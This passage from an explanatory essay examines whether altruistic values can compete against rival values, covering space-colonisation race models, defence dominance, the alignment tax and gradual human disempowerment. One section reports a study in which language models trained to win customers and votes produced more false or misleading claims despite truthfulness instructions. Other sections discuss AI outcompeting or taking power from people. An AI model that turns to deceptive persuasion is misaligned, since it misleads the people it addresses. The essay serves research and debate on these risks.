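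Finally, Crawford argues that Christiano's allies could control everything and still fail to get what they want. They might build powerful AI that didn't share their values, or that shared values they would later regret, or they might come into conflict with aliens. Fanatics could fail too, but Crawford doesn't think this offsets the risk, because there are many more ways for the future to go badly than well.

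### A narrow target

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, takes this idea further. An earlier Forethought essay had argued that only a small range of likely futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. Even if concern for distant people survives and those who hold it get to spend their wealth, they could still fail to bring about one of those futures.

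Two people who agree that happiness is all that matters and that more is always better still have to decide which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer produces the most of them from a given amount of energy. The range of possible experiences may be vast and include kinds nobody has ever had. If the two choose differently, each may think the other has wasted nearly everything.

Forethought therefore doubts Christiano's view that reflection would bring people's values close together. It compares reflection to walking from a shared starting point. After ten metres people are still near one another, but after a hundred miles small differences in direction have left them far apart. People today have done little moral reflection, and much of what they agree in valuing, such as health and wealth, is useful for almost any aim. Forethought thinks agreement is more likely if there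 are moral facts to discover, but even then people might not want to act on them.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, previously estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it might be. These arguments include some grounds for optimism, and he now estimates 5% to 10%. His estimate covers all futures in which humanity survives, whereas Christiano's similar-looking factor of 10 assumes successful bargaining among people's long-term interests.

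If nobody aimed at the welfare of distant people, as in Hanson's forecast, some good things would still exist because they were useful. Agents who want descendants need knowledge and engineering, and they produce a great deal of life. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, because agents tend to produce much more of something when they value it for its own sake. Someone who loves owning books, for example, will end up with far more of them than someone who only wants to be well read.

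Forethought also responds to the argument that selection favours altruists because they save more. It accepts that altruists may gain influence this way, but points out that many patient people aren't altruists. One example is the rival Christiano describes, who wants copies of himself. Others might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies.

Great wealth might not make such people generous either. The usual argument is that they will run out of things to buy for themselves and turn to helping others. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would bring in $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about people who might be millions of times richer, but it doesn't suggest that generosity rises automatically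 with wealth.

Selection may also be too slow to matter. If people make the most important decisions soon, and those decisions last, patient people won't have centuries to accumulate wealth. Trade could shift resources to them much faster. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades might exchange his claim to a distant galaxy for a more comfortable life now, and a patient buyer would gain in one deal what might otherwise take centuries to save.

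Trade is also Forethought's main hope for getting close to the best futures. If most people want a pleasant society in our own galaxy, and a minority wants to fill all the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both groups can have nearly everything they want. But these gains depend on people wanting different things, and selection for patience would remove some of those differences. Once everyone cares about the distant future, nobody will trade away a galaxy for a comfortable decade. Forethought expects little gain from trade among groups that don't discount the future and can always use more resources, and selection for patience would tend to leave these groups in control.

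What altruists could achieve would then depend mostly on how much they owned before trading began. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people who can always use more resources as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of that group. If the group's wealth were divided evenly, about nine tenths would belong to people who were just as patient but had different goals.

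## How much ground would a caring civilisation lose in a race through space?

A race to settle space allows unusually exact answers because each star goes to whoever gets there first and physics limits how fast anyone can travel. Hanson built a model of this kind while asking why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Fourteen years later, Shulman responded to it by inventing the Eudaimonians, who want star systems full of happy people, and the Locusts, who only want to expand.

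### Hanson's wildfire

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and later sends out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. Colonists choose which oases to aim for, how long to build up resources before launching, and how many seeds to launch. They also choose the seeds' speed, toughness and range.

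Suppose a colony waits s years and then launches seeds that fly a distance x at speed v. One generation takes

T = s + x/v,

so the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. If the colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the flight, it founds G = N/A new colonies on average. A longer wait raises N, because the colony has more to spend, but it also raises T.

At the front of the wave nearly every oasis is empty, so a faster lineage can always find somewhere to land. Suppose each colony in one lineage waits 100 years, then launches 1,000 seeds that fly 50 light-years at half the speed of light. If one seed in 100 survives, each colony founds ten more, and the lineage advances at a quarter of the speed of light. Colonies in a rival lineage launch after only 60 years, when they can build just 100 seeds. Each founds only one more colony, but the rival pulls ahead because it covers 50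 light-years every 160 years instead of every 200. Hanson concludes that at a stable leading edge, only one seed from each oasis survives on average, because a lineage that could manage more would advance faster by leaving sooner or flying farther.

Colonists at the front would also devote enormous resources to making their seeds tough. If every stretch of the journey is equally dangerous and one plain seed in a trillion survives, making the seeds twice as tough would raise that to one in a million. Each tougher seed would then be worth building even if it took up to a million times the resources of a plain one.

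Colonists don't have to set out to win for this to happen. Hanson assumes that they want different things, that colonies decide for themselves, and that the race goes on for long enough. Those who stop to build something lasting fall behind, and after many generations nobody at the front is descended from them. The colonists who remain at the front have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, but they care less about returns the further these fall behind it. So selection favours patience here too, but not for the returns from settling down.

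Bad luck leaves many colonists behind the front of the colonisation wave. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they spend what they have on trying to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because resources that can't support rapid growth go unused. Such a wave could therefore have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left the Sun and its neighbours looking untouched.

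A slower civilisation might arrive later and use the resources the first wave left behind. Hanson notes that a second wave travelling at 79% of the speed of the first would reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. He says that perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is that it ignores slower waves, whose colonists might want quite different things.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, allows for more life behind the colonisation front. Colonists could keep up with the front for a long time even if they occasionally left a tiny fraction of their resources at an oasis far behind it, along with a few people who had stopped trying to keep up. Those people could develop the oasis and then settle the abandoned ones nearby. Selection acts only weakly against leaving people behind, so those who stay could have almost any values. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance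 that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### Shulman's trillionth

On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman estimates how much data a civilisation would have to add to its probes to carry a plan for happy lives through the whole race. He assumes that both civilisations use self-replicating probes. Each probe needs an artificial intelligence to run it, star maps and a large technical library, which together take up perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to start creating happy lives after the race might add a billionth to that. It could describe those lives in detail, or just tell the probe to obey orders that will arrive later.

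Data would be a small part of a probe's mass compared with its engines, fuel and shielding. Shulman therefore suggests that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, which is less than four days of flight near the speed of light. Random differences, such as the distances between stars or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

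Selection has limited room to work in, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to reach them. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years. If the supply of reachable, unclaimed stars were endless, even this handicap would eventually be ruinous, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them.

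Simple geometry shows how small the handicap has to be. Suppose two civilisations start a distance d apart, their probes fly in straight lines at steady speeds, and one civilisation is slower by a fraction ε. Ignoring the expansion of space, the slower civilisation gets there first everywhere inside a sphere with a radius of about

d/(2ε).

Shulman imagines a starting distance of 10 light-years, which gives these results:

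| Speed lost | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Radius the Eudaimonians reach first |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | Beyond the reachable universe |
| One part in a billion | 10 light-years | 5 billion light-years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light-years | 5 million light-years |
| 1% | 100 million light-years | 500 light-years |

Between such close neighbours, a handicap starts to matter at about one part in three billion. Shulman's figure is about 300 times smaller, but it is a guess about machines nobody has built. If the real handicap were one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would be confined to the Milky Way and the nearest galaxies. Civilisations that started farther apart could tolerate much larger handicaps. If they started 300 million light-years apart, even a 1% handicap would leave the slower one a region about 15 billion light-years in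 radius.

The race might also not start until both sides had equally good probes. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Rivals who expect their technology to improve therefore have reason to delay launching until it stops improving.

Shulman's remaining argument concerns waste. Locusts behind the front might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching it. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes and send advice that speeds up the leaders by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would copy them as long as this brought in more resources than it used up. But as the universe fills, fewer places are left to win, so burning resources gains less. Probes that reach the last systems have no reason to burn them, because there is nowhere further to go.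 Shulman adds that an even split of the universe without waste could be half as good as a universe run entirely by Eudaimonians.

Hanson accepted the logic in a comment on the post and said his 2008 chapter had discussed the same switch from racing to settling. He added that the switch requires "a lot of foresight and self-control", because colonists have to compete as hard as anyone else and then recognise when to stop. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. His reply works if the program stays the same through every copy.

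### Burning a galaxy for 1%

In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that Locusts, which burn all of each galaxy they reach to get to the next one 1% faster, might have an advantage that nobody else would want to copy. Anyone who wants to use galaxies, even just to make paperclips, would have nothing left to use if they did the same.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary wasteful competition. If the Eudaimonians were racing someone who wanted paperclips, both sides would lose by burning galaxies, so both would gain from agreeing to stop. Locusts like burning galaxies, so they have no reason to agree. This makes them a counterexample to the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals.

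Over 10 billion light-years, a 1% difference in speed produces a lag of 100 million light-years, ten billion times Shulman's lag. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, Eudaimonians who never burned anything would get a region 500 light-years in radius. At the density of stars near the Sun, that region would contain about two million of the roughly 10^22 stars in the reachable universe.

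The Eudaimonians would do much better to burn galaxies for a while. Suppose the farthest reachable galaxies are 10 billion light-years away and the two civilisations spread outwards side by side. The Eudaimonians keep level by burning every galaxy on their side for the first half of the distance, and then stop. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they have burned only an eighth of their side. The Locusts are then 1% faster and can cut in from the border, but the Eudaimonians lose only about 7% of what remains. They end up with about four fifths of their side unburned, provided the Locusts can't take it from them later. The Locusts burn their own side completely, whatever the Eudaimonians do.

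It is also doubtful that burning a galaxy would buy 1%. Sandberg considers a civilisation that turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. Their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is at most

√(1 − f²).

If half of the matter goes into the probes and the rest into fuel, they reach 87% of the speed of light. If only a tenth goes into the probes, they reach 99.5%, and no amount of extra fuel can make them 1% faster. Dust and gas between the stars may keep them well below that speed, because near the speed of light a grain of dust hits like a bomb and even thin gas irradiates the probes. More resources allow heavier shields, but these help only up to a point.

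Sandberg finds that a small part of the space a civilisation will settle can supply all the energy it can usefully spend on speed. Flying extremely close to the speed of light would take about 100 million times as much energy as flying at 87% of it. But if matter were spread evenly, a civilisation could collect that much from a sphere only 464 times as wide as the one needed for the slower speed. He concludes that settling the universe need not waste a significant share of it.

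Selection would also have fewer generations to act over in Sandberg's picture than in Hanson's. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so colonists had to move in short hops. At 10 light-years a hop, they would need a billion generations to cross 10 billion light-years. Sandberg expects probes to fly straight to distant galaxies. For probes that travel at half the speed of light, stopping every billion years to speed up again gives nearly all the benefit of stopping constantly. A lineage would therefore have few chances to burn an oasis for an advantage that its descendants inherit.

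He does allow that one strategy could use almost unlimited resources. When both sides' probes fly at the highest possible speed, either side can still improve its chances by launching more of them, including risky ones that will probably break down, which he compares to lottery tickets. If the Locusts send 99 probes to a galaxy for every one the Eudaimonians send, and all the probes are equally likely to arrive first, the Locusts will win 99 out of 100 such galaxies. This matters most for close neighbours. If they start 10 light-years apart, no galaxy is more than 10 light-years closer to one than to the other, so either side could reach nearly any galaxy first. The Eudaimonians would have to launch extra probes too, but using up a few nearby galaxies to do so would be a small loss compared with gaining a share of all the others.

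### Holding on to what they win

These results assume that a civilisation keeps whatever it reaches first. If the Locusts can take the Eudaimonians' resources once the race is over, the Eudaimonians will eventually lose their share, even if they win half the universe.

The loss depends on whether there is a defensive advantage, meaning that holding resources takes much less spending than seizing them. Suppose a defender can stop an attack by spending 1/k as much as the attacker does. If a rival has m times the defender's wealth and puts all of it into the attack, the defender has to spend m/k of its own wealth. Against an equally wealthy rival, the defender spends 1% if k is 100, leaving 99% for happy lives, but has to spend everything if k is 1. Carlsmith points out that an arms race with Locusts would be hard to end by agreement, because they enjoy building weapons. But Locusts can't also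 build weapons from a galaxy they have burned for speed.

When a reader raised the problem of defence, Shulman suggested that eudaimonians who couldn't hold their territory might spend their resources quickly, before anyone took them, since even a short-lived colony could run a great many happy minds on computers. But this could be far worse than waiting, because computers can do more with the same energy when their surroundings are colder, and the universe is still cooling. Sandberg cites an estimate, from a paper he co-wrote, that using resources too early could reduce the amount of computation they support by a factor of 10^30.

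Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes a "natural defensive advantage", on the grounds that interstellar travel takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up far more than the oasis was worth. Long-range weapons might take few resources, but they would probably destroy an oasis without capturing what it held. Sandberg also assumes that nobody can take claimed territory, because owners can threaten to destroy their resources if anyone invades, leaving the invader with a loss. He says this fails if the invader wants something other than resources. It might fail against Locusts, since some of them may not care whether they or the owners burn the resources.

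The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more detailed physical case for defence in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, although he warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, has gone through the analysis. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations with perfected technology, each filling one of two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart.

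The attacker could combine the output of many stars into a laser that delivers 10^35 watts. Blowing up the Earth takes about 10^32 joules, so the laser could do it in about a thousandth of a second, and the beam would arrive without warning. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Over those 5 million years, a space habitat wandering at one kilometre per second could move up to 17 light-years in any direction. A defender could therefore take its stars apart for fuel and live in billions of moving habitats.

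Projectiles can correct their aim on the way, but they are slower than light. One launched at 90% of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99.9%, the defender would have about 2,500 years of warning. The defender only has to push the projectile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than the attacker used to launch it.

An invasion fleet has to slow down, and its exhaust would make it visible for thousands of years. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge explains that invaders can't count on finding equipment at their destination to stop them, so they have to bring braking fuel, which must also be accelerated at launch. By Sandberg's formula, a ship that brakes from 87% of the speed of light needs 3.7 kilograms at launch for every kilogram it delivers,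 even with a perfect engine. With a fusion rocket, it needs about 64,000 kilograms. Settlers have to brake too, but their payload can weigh a few grams and grow in peace, while an invader has to arrive ready to fight a whole galaxy.

These arguments apply to civilisations that are mature, spread out and prepared. Wiblin says a young civilisation, or one that keeps everything around fixed stars and planets, would be far easier to destroy. In a race between neighbours, every colony near the border would start out young, with Locusts a few light-years away instead of millions. The defenders would lose much of the benefit of distance when they had the least time to prepare. Self-replicating machines that slipped into a galaxy unnoticed could also build an army there and attack at close range. The economic case against war assumes an attacker seeking profit. Wiblin makes an exception for one that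 values destruction for its own sake, though he thinks its campaign would be visible across the universe and might bring others into the war.

A reader of Carlsmith's talk raised the worse possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone could set it off, an agent with few resources could ruin everyone, and local defences would not help. Locusts who want to keep expanding would have no obvious reason to set it off, but someone might threaten to.

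Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics and is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win. The same reader thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in most respects, and so estimated that letting Locusts compete freely would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. The 80% is one person's judgement, with no calculation behind it.

The 20% figure also seems to rest on the assumption that we lose everything to Locusts when attack has the advantage and almost nothing when defence does. That makes sense only if Locusts start with very little territory, because a defensive advantage protects their territory too. If they claim 1% of the universe in the race, our expected loss is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%. If they claim half, as in Shulman's even split, the expected loss is 60%.

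## Which values put even a capable planner at a disadvantage?

Locusts are an extreme case, and in the same talk Carlsmith looked for other values that might hold back an agent that plans well. He first separated three things that usually go together: the labour that gets something done, the values that direct the labour, and what those values are about. If parents hire a guard to watch their children at night, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents care about.

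Carlsmith thinks that once machines can do everything people can, human labour will be uncompetitive in almost every job. Some customers might still want a human priest or poet, but only those who still have money could pay for one. Human values needn't become uncompetitive too. A woman who can't out-earn a machine could own one that competes as hard as any rival and spends what it earns on her grandchildren. Carlsmith finds this picture alien, and he isn't sure that an agent's values and abilities can be separated so neatly.

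A capable planner could still be at a disadvantage because getting a machine to pursue her aims may take extra work, which AI researchers call an alignment tax. Her aims may also rule out things that her rivals are willing to do. Better engineering could remove the alignment tax, but her aims would still limit what she was willing to do.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

Carlsmith's contrast between Locusts and rivals who would both gain by ending a wasteful race applies to other values too. He calls such a race negative-sum competition because it leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. One of his examples is an arms race. Suppose two countries each have an income of 100 and can spend either 10 or 30 on weapons. If they spend the same amount, neither can conquer the other, but a country that spends 10 while its neighbour spends 30 will lose a war.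 Both therefore spend 30 and have 70 left, although each would have 90 if they agreed to spend 10. Compliance may be hard to check, but both countries want the agreement to work.

Now suppose they have agreed to spend 10, and one of them could get a stronger army for the same money by conscripting teenagers, which its neighbour refuses to do. An agreement against conscripting teenagers would take away the first country's advantage and give it nothing it wants. It might agree if its neighbour paid it, but then the neighbour would be poorer because of its scruples.

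Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a well-known essay about competition by the blogger Scott Alexander, doesn't separate these cases well enough. Alexander described what he called multipolar traps, in which one competitor gets ahead by sacrificing something that everybody values. He argued that the others must then sacrifice it too or lose their place to someone less scrupulous. *Notes From Moloch* sorts Alexander's examples into prisoner's dilemmas, such as overfishing, and races to the bottom, such as Malthusian traps.

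Overfishing is clearly negative-sum, because every fisherman wants there to be fish next year, but a Malthusian trap might not be. If families reluctantly give up music to raise more children, a limit on family size could make them all better off. But families who never cared about music have lost nothing, and the limit would only hold them back. This difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes rivals can reach an agreement, but less to Alexander, who puts his hope in a "Gardener", a power that would protect human values from competition altogether.

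*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them only 95% selfish would nearly be enough for niceness to win. A little generosity probably does make fishing agreements easier to keep, but it helps less against a rival who gains from doing something he sees nothing wrong with.

A scruple puts an agent at a disadvantage only if some rival lacks it. When a listener suggested that such disadvantages might affect bad values as often as good ones, Carlsmith admitted that he was cheating slightly, since he could pick any rival from all possible value systems. It would be surprising if none of them had an advantage over ours, but the ones that do may never appear. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since the winner can depend on the environment, just as a shark would beat a gorilla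 in water but lose to it on land.

### Refusing to lie or steal

An agent that won't lie or steal has fewer options than a rival that will. Whether this puts it at a disadvantage depends on how often people catch liars. Suppose a trader can make an extra $20 on a sale by lying, but loses $1,000 of future business whenever a customer finds out. If customers catch one lie in twenty, each lie costs her $50 on average, so she earns more by being honest. If they catch only one in a hundred, the average cost falls to $10, and she earns more by lying.

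Patient traders give more weight to the business a lie could lose them, so selection for patience should discourage lies that are likely to come out. But a trader who lies only when it is profitable will still do at least as well as one who never lies, unless others can tell them apart. If they can, perhaps because future minds can inspect one another, the trader who never lies could get loans and alliances that nobody would offer an opportunist. This argument is weaker for theft, since a thief doesn't need the victim's trust.

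There is some experimental evidence that competing for an audience encourages deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and another language model, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more messages like the winner. In one variant of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

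They tested the trained models on about a thousand new products, candidates and stories, and used a further language model to look for false or misleading claims. The results for the version with reasons were:

| Model and task | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
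| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their summary also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in the version of the training that produced that rise.

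The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The rise in deception depended more on the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people demographic profiles, with facts such as age and income, instead of biographies, misleading sales claims still became more common, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

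This is very weak evidence about the long run. The simulated customers made one choice each and couldn't return a faulty product or warn their friends, and El and Zou note that real users might punish made-up claims. The models also had no long-term plan. Training strengthened whatever behaviour had won the last contest, much as evolution strengthened the salmon's urge to swim upstream. The experiment shows that selection can favour deception in agents like these, but it doesn't show that an honest agent planning centuries ahead would lose.

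### Refusing to cause suffering

Some ways of competing may create what an agent wants to prevent. Suppose frightened and miserable workers produced 5% more than contented ones. A rival who doesn't care about misery would use them. Someone who wants a happy future could do the same, but she would cause suffering for as long as the competition lasted, and by her own standards that might be worse than losing. Someone who values freedom could face the same choice if tyranny were more competitive. Carlsmith warns against taking much comfort from the success of liberal societies, because it covers only about a hundred years and some harsher system may compete better.

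Misery may not make anyone more productive over long periods, and Hanson's hard-working uploads need not feel pain. If misery does raise productivity, she could still bargain with a rival who is merely indifferent to suffering, by paying him a little more than the 5% he would lose by treating his workers well. This would prevent the suffering, but she would bear the cost of treating both his workers and her own well. If she had to pay every year, her share of resources would keep falling.

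Her willingness to give up resources to prevent suffering also invites threats, because a rival who knows about it can threaten to cause more suffering. Christiano's list of ways that strategy stealing can fail includes threats to destroy things of value. Taylor's theorem covers contests for a fixed total, so it doesn't apply when one side can make the total smaller. Her best response is probably to commit to never giving in, so that nobody gains by threatening her. She then has to convince her rivals that she means it, and accept the harm if one of them carries out a threat anyway.

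### Protecting people who can't protect themselves

An agent that values human life has to provide people with food, air and a narrow range of temperatures, which an agent that wants only paperclips doesn't have to do. Christiano lists another reason why pursuing some values requires living people. If people haven't yet worked out what they want, some of them have to survive to decide what to do with the resources their machines have gathered.

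This handicap may be quite small, because the cost of keeping people alive need not rise as an agent gets richer. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn 3% a year, and one of them spends 1% of its first year's income on keeping people alive. If the yearly cost never rises, the agent can set aside 1% of its wealth and pay the cost forever from the interest. This is equivalent to starting with 1% less, so its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 49.7% and stays there. If the cost grows as fast as the agent's wealth, that wealth grows at only 2.97% a year, and the agent's share falls to about 43% after a thousand years.

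Supporting and protecting people may well become more expensive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that machines might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities unaffordable in a rich economy. Defence could also become more expensive, because a rival that can't destroy an agent's machines might threaten the people they protect. The agent would then need better defences whenever its rival's weapons improved.

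### Losing the argument

Values can also lose followers without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose each year one in 1,000 people who care about everyone equally switches to putting their own nation first, and one in 2,000 switches the other way. The shares stabilize when equal numbers switch in each direction, which happens when a third of people care about everyone equally. If nobody switched back, the first group would shrink to 37% of its original size in a thousand years and keep shrinking.

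Values could erode because some are easier to argue for than others, whether or not the arguments are good. Changing one's mind after finding better reasons doesn't count as erosion. A capable planner might protect its values by refusing to listen to arguments, but it would also miss good ones and might keep a mistaken value for a very long time. Asking an AI it trusts to check arguments for manipulation seems better, provided that the AI can recognise manipulation as well as rivals can produce it.

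### Stopping to reflect

An agent can also fall behind by taking time to think. Suppose two civilisations are 10 light-years apart and all their probes travel at nearly the speed of light. If one launches more than about ten years after the other, it won't reach any star first, because its neighbour's probes will already have passed it. A civilisation that spent a century debating what to do with the universe could therefore lose it to a neighbour that launched sooner.

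Christiano answers that a civilisation can compete first and reflect later. Shulman suggested that it could launch its probes at once and send them instructions afterwards, which would give it millions of years to think. The civilisation might also recover from a late start if it used the time to build faster probes, since Sandberg found that over long distances a tiny gain in speed makes up for years of delay.

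Not every decision can wait that long. Carlsmith worries about an agent that adopts, without thinking, a cruel strategy it would have rejected after a little thought. In the discussion of his post on strategy stealing, Christiano was particularly concerned that people would hand their resources to an AI that didn't share their aims because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai raised a related problem in the same discussion. People may discover on reflection that they should have cared much more about the distant future. He argued that if a more patient AI gained even a one-time advantage in the meantime, people could lose much of what the universe might have offered them.

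### Goals that are hard to check

Other items on Christiano's list concern aims that are hard to measure. It is easier to build an AI that raises a company's profits than one that makes its customers' lives go well, because profits appear in the company's accounts. Founders of institutions have the same difficulty directing their staff. Allies also unite more easily around a simple goal. An agent with a simple, measurable aim can therefore delegate more, with less supervision, than one that wants people to flourish.

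One reply is to give AI helpers a simple goal for the time being. Christiano suggests, for example, telling them to gain flexible influence that the user can later use to get what she wants. Wei Dai doubted that this would work, because an AI that defers to its user will also defer to her mistakes, which may include failing to understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it.

Wei Dai also pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing described AI systems with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow tasks to argue that AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that he had always meant what users would want on reflection, and that he was describing an AI trained with the help of an even more capable one. If that works, a user could benefit from strategies she doesn't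 understand. But the AI would have to be able to tell what she would want on reflection, and building such an AI is a large part of the alignment problem.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Firms and governments also act for people whose interests are hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could turn such institutions away from human interests even if every AI system did what its operators asked. People now influence institutions by voting, choosing what to buy, and doing work that the institutions depend on. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour.

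If machines replaced workers, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments are funded mainly by sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way, and if machines also did the work of soldiers and police, these governments would have less to fear from a revolt.

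Competition would push institutions to rely less on people, even if their leaders disliked it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every major decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that kept human officers in charge of its defences might fear a neighbour that didn't. People also couldn't count on one institution to correct another. If governments taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy things, but their money would come from a government that no longer depended on them.

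This argument challenges Carlsmith's separation of labour from values. Human values can direct machine labour only if people own or control the machines, and most people now get their income from work. Kulveit and colleagues say that unless societies redistribute wealth on an unprecedented scale, households would lose purchasing power along with their wages. In the milder version of their forecast, people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe version, they can no longer get what they need to survive.

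One critic argued in an online discussion that none of this would threaten humanity's existence if people could build AI that reliably served them. People could ask their own AI systems for advice and would be warned that they were losing control. The critic added that keeping everyone alive would take only a small part of a very rich economy. A defender of the paper answered that a polite and honest AI might tell its user that her government needed massive reform but decline to help her bring it about. The critic's argument is strongest for people who own a lot when the change begins, because good advice gives much less protection to someone with no property and no job.

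*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while people gradually lose power. That assumption could fail if, for example, mass unemployment led to unrest that shut down power stations and chip factories, or left companies with too few customers to pay for better AI. Either might interrupt the process, but wouldn't necessarily give people back their influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become customers themselves, which would make companies less dependent on human buyers.

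Another reader questioned how gradual the loss would be, citing Europe's kings. Britain's monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but only after revolutionaries had driven the king's government out of America and executed the king of France. The reader thought that in a similar transfer to AI, machines would take some countries by force and others would then surrender without a fight. If so, much of the harm from competition between institutions would come from making people easier to rob, and owners whose property was secure could keep their influence long after they stopped working.

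## Can agents pass their values on unchanged?

An owner with secure property can still lose her influence if her heirs want something else. Such value drift can happen without competition, but when agents do compete, it gives selection new types of agent to act on.

Selection can't create a type that doesn't exist. In the replicator equation, the change in a type's share is proportional to its current share, so a share of zero stays at zero. If every agent copied its values perfectly, selection could only change how common each of the starting values was. Suppose the agent most eager to expand today grows at 5% a year. With perfect copying, no later agent would be more eager. If copies vary a little, one of them might grow at 5.1%, and one of its own copies at 5.2%. After enough such steps, the leading agents could want things that no agent wanted at the start.

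Perfect copying wouldn't protect a value from competing values that already exist. Bostrom points out that some people today would willingly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. If such people can outgrow everyone else, they would still do so even if no new types arose. But if Christiano is right that capable planners grow equally fast whatever their final goals, perfect copying would let each of them keep its share permanently.

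### Copying without mistakes

Christiano blamed poor copying for much of the gap between his argument and human history. Computers copy data far more accurately than families pass on values. Suppose an agent's aims fill a file of a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping whenever the agent copies itself. A single file would pick up about a thousand errors per copy. If the agent keeps three files and settles each bit by majority vote, an error gets through only when at least two files are wrong in the same place, which happens about once in 300 copies. With five files, an error gets through about once in a hundred million copies.

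Living cells also correct their errors, but less thoroughly, so enough remain for evolution to continue. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that DNA copying initially makes about one error per 100,000 letters, and that proofreading and repair reduce this at least a hundredfold.

Shulman argued that space probes could carry the same instructions across the universe by using redundant copies and error-correcting codes. Bostrom adds that an upload could check several times that a copy is identical to the original before running it. He also cites a proposal by Drexler to encrypt a replicator's control system. A single wrong bit would then scramble the whole program when the replicator decrypted it, so mutants would almost certainly fail to work, leaving no variants for selection to act on.

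The majority vote works only if errors occur independently in each file. A design fault or a deliberate attack could change all five files in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Even so, random copying errors are probably the easiest part of the problem to solve.

### Change without copying errors

Bostrom thinks agents' values could drift even if every copy were perfect. An upload might start as an exact copy of a woman who loves music, spend two hundred years running a mine, and end up caring mostly about mining. New abilities and ideas can also change what someone wants. In an economy of rented modules, parts from different minds might interact in ways nobody predicted.

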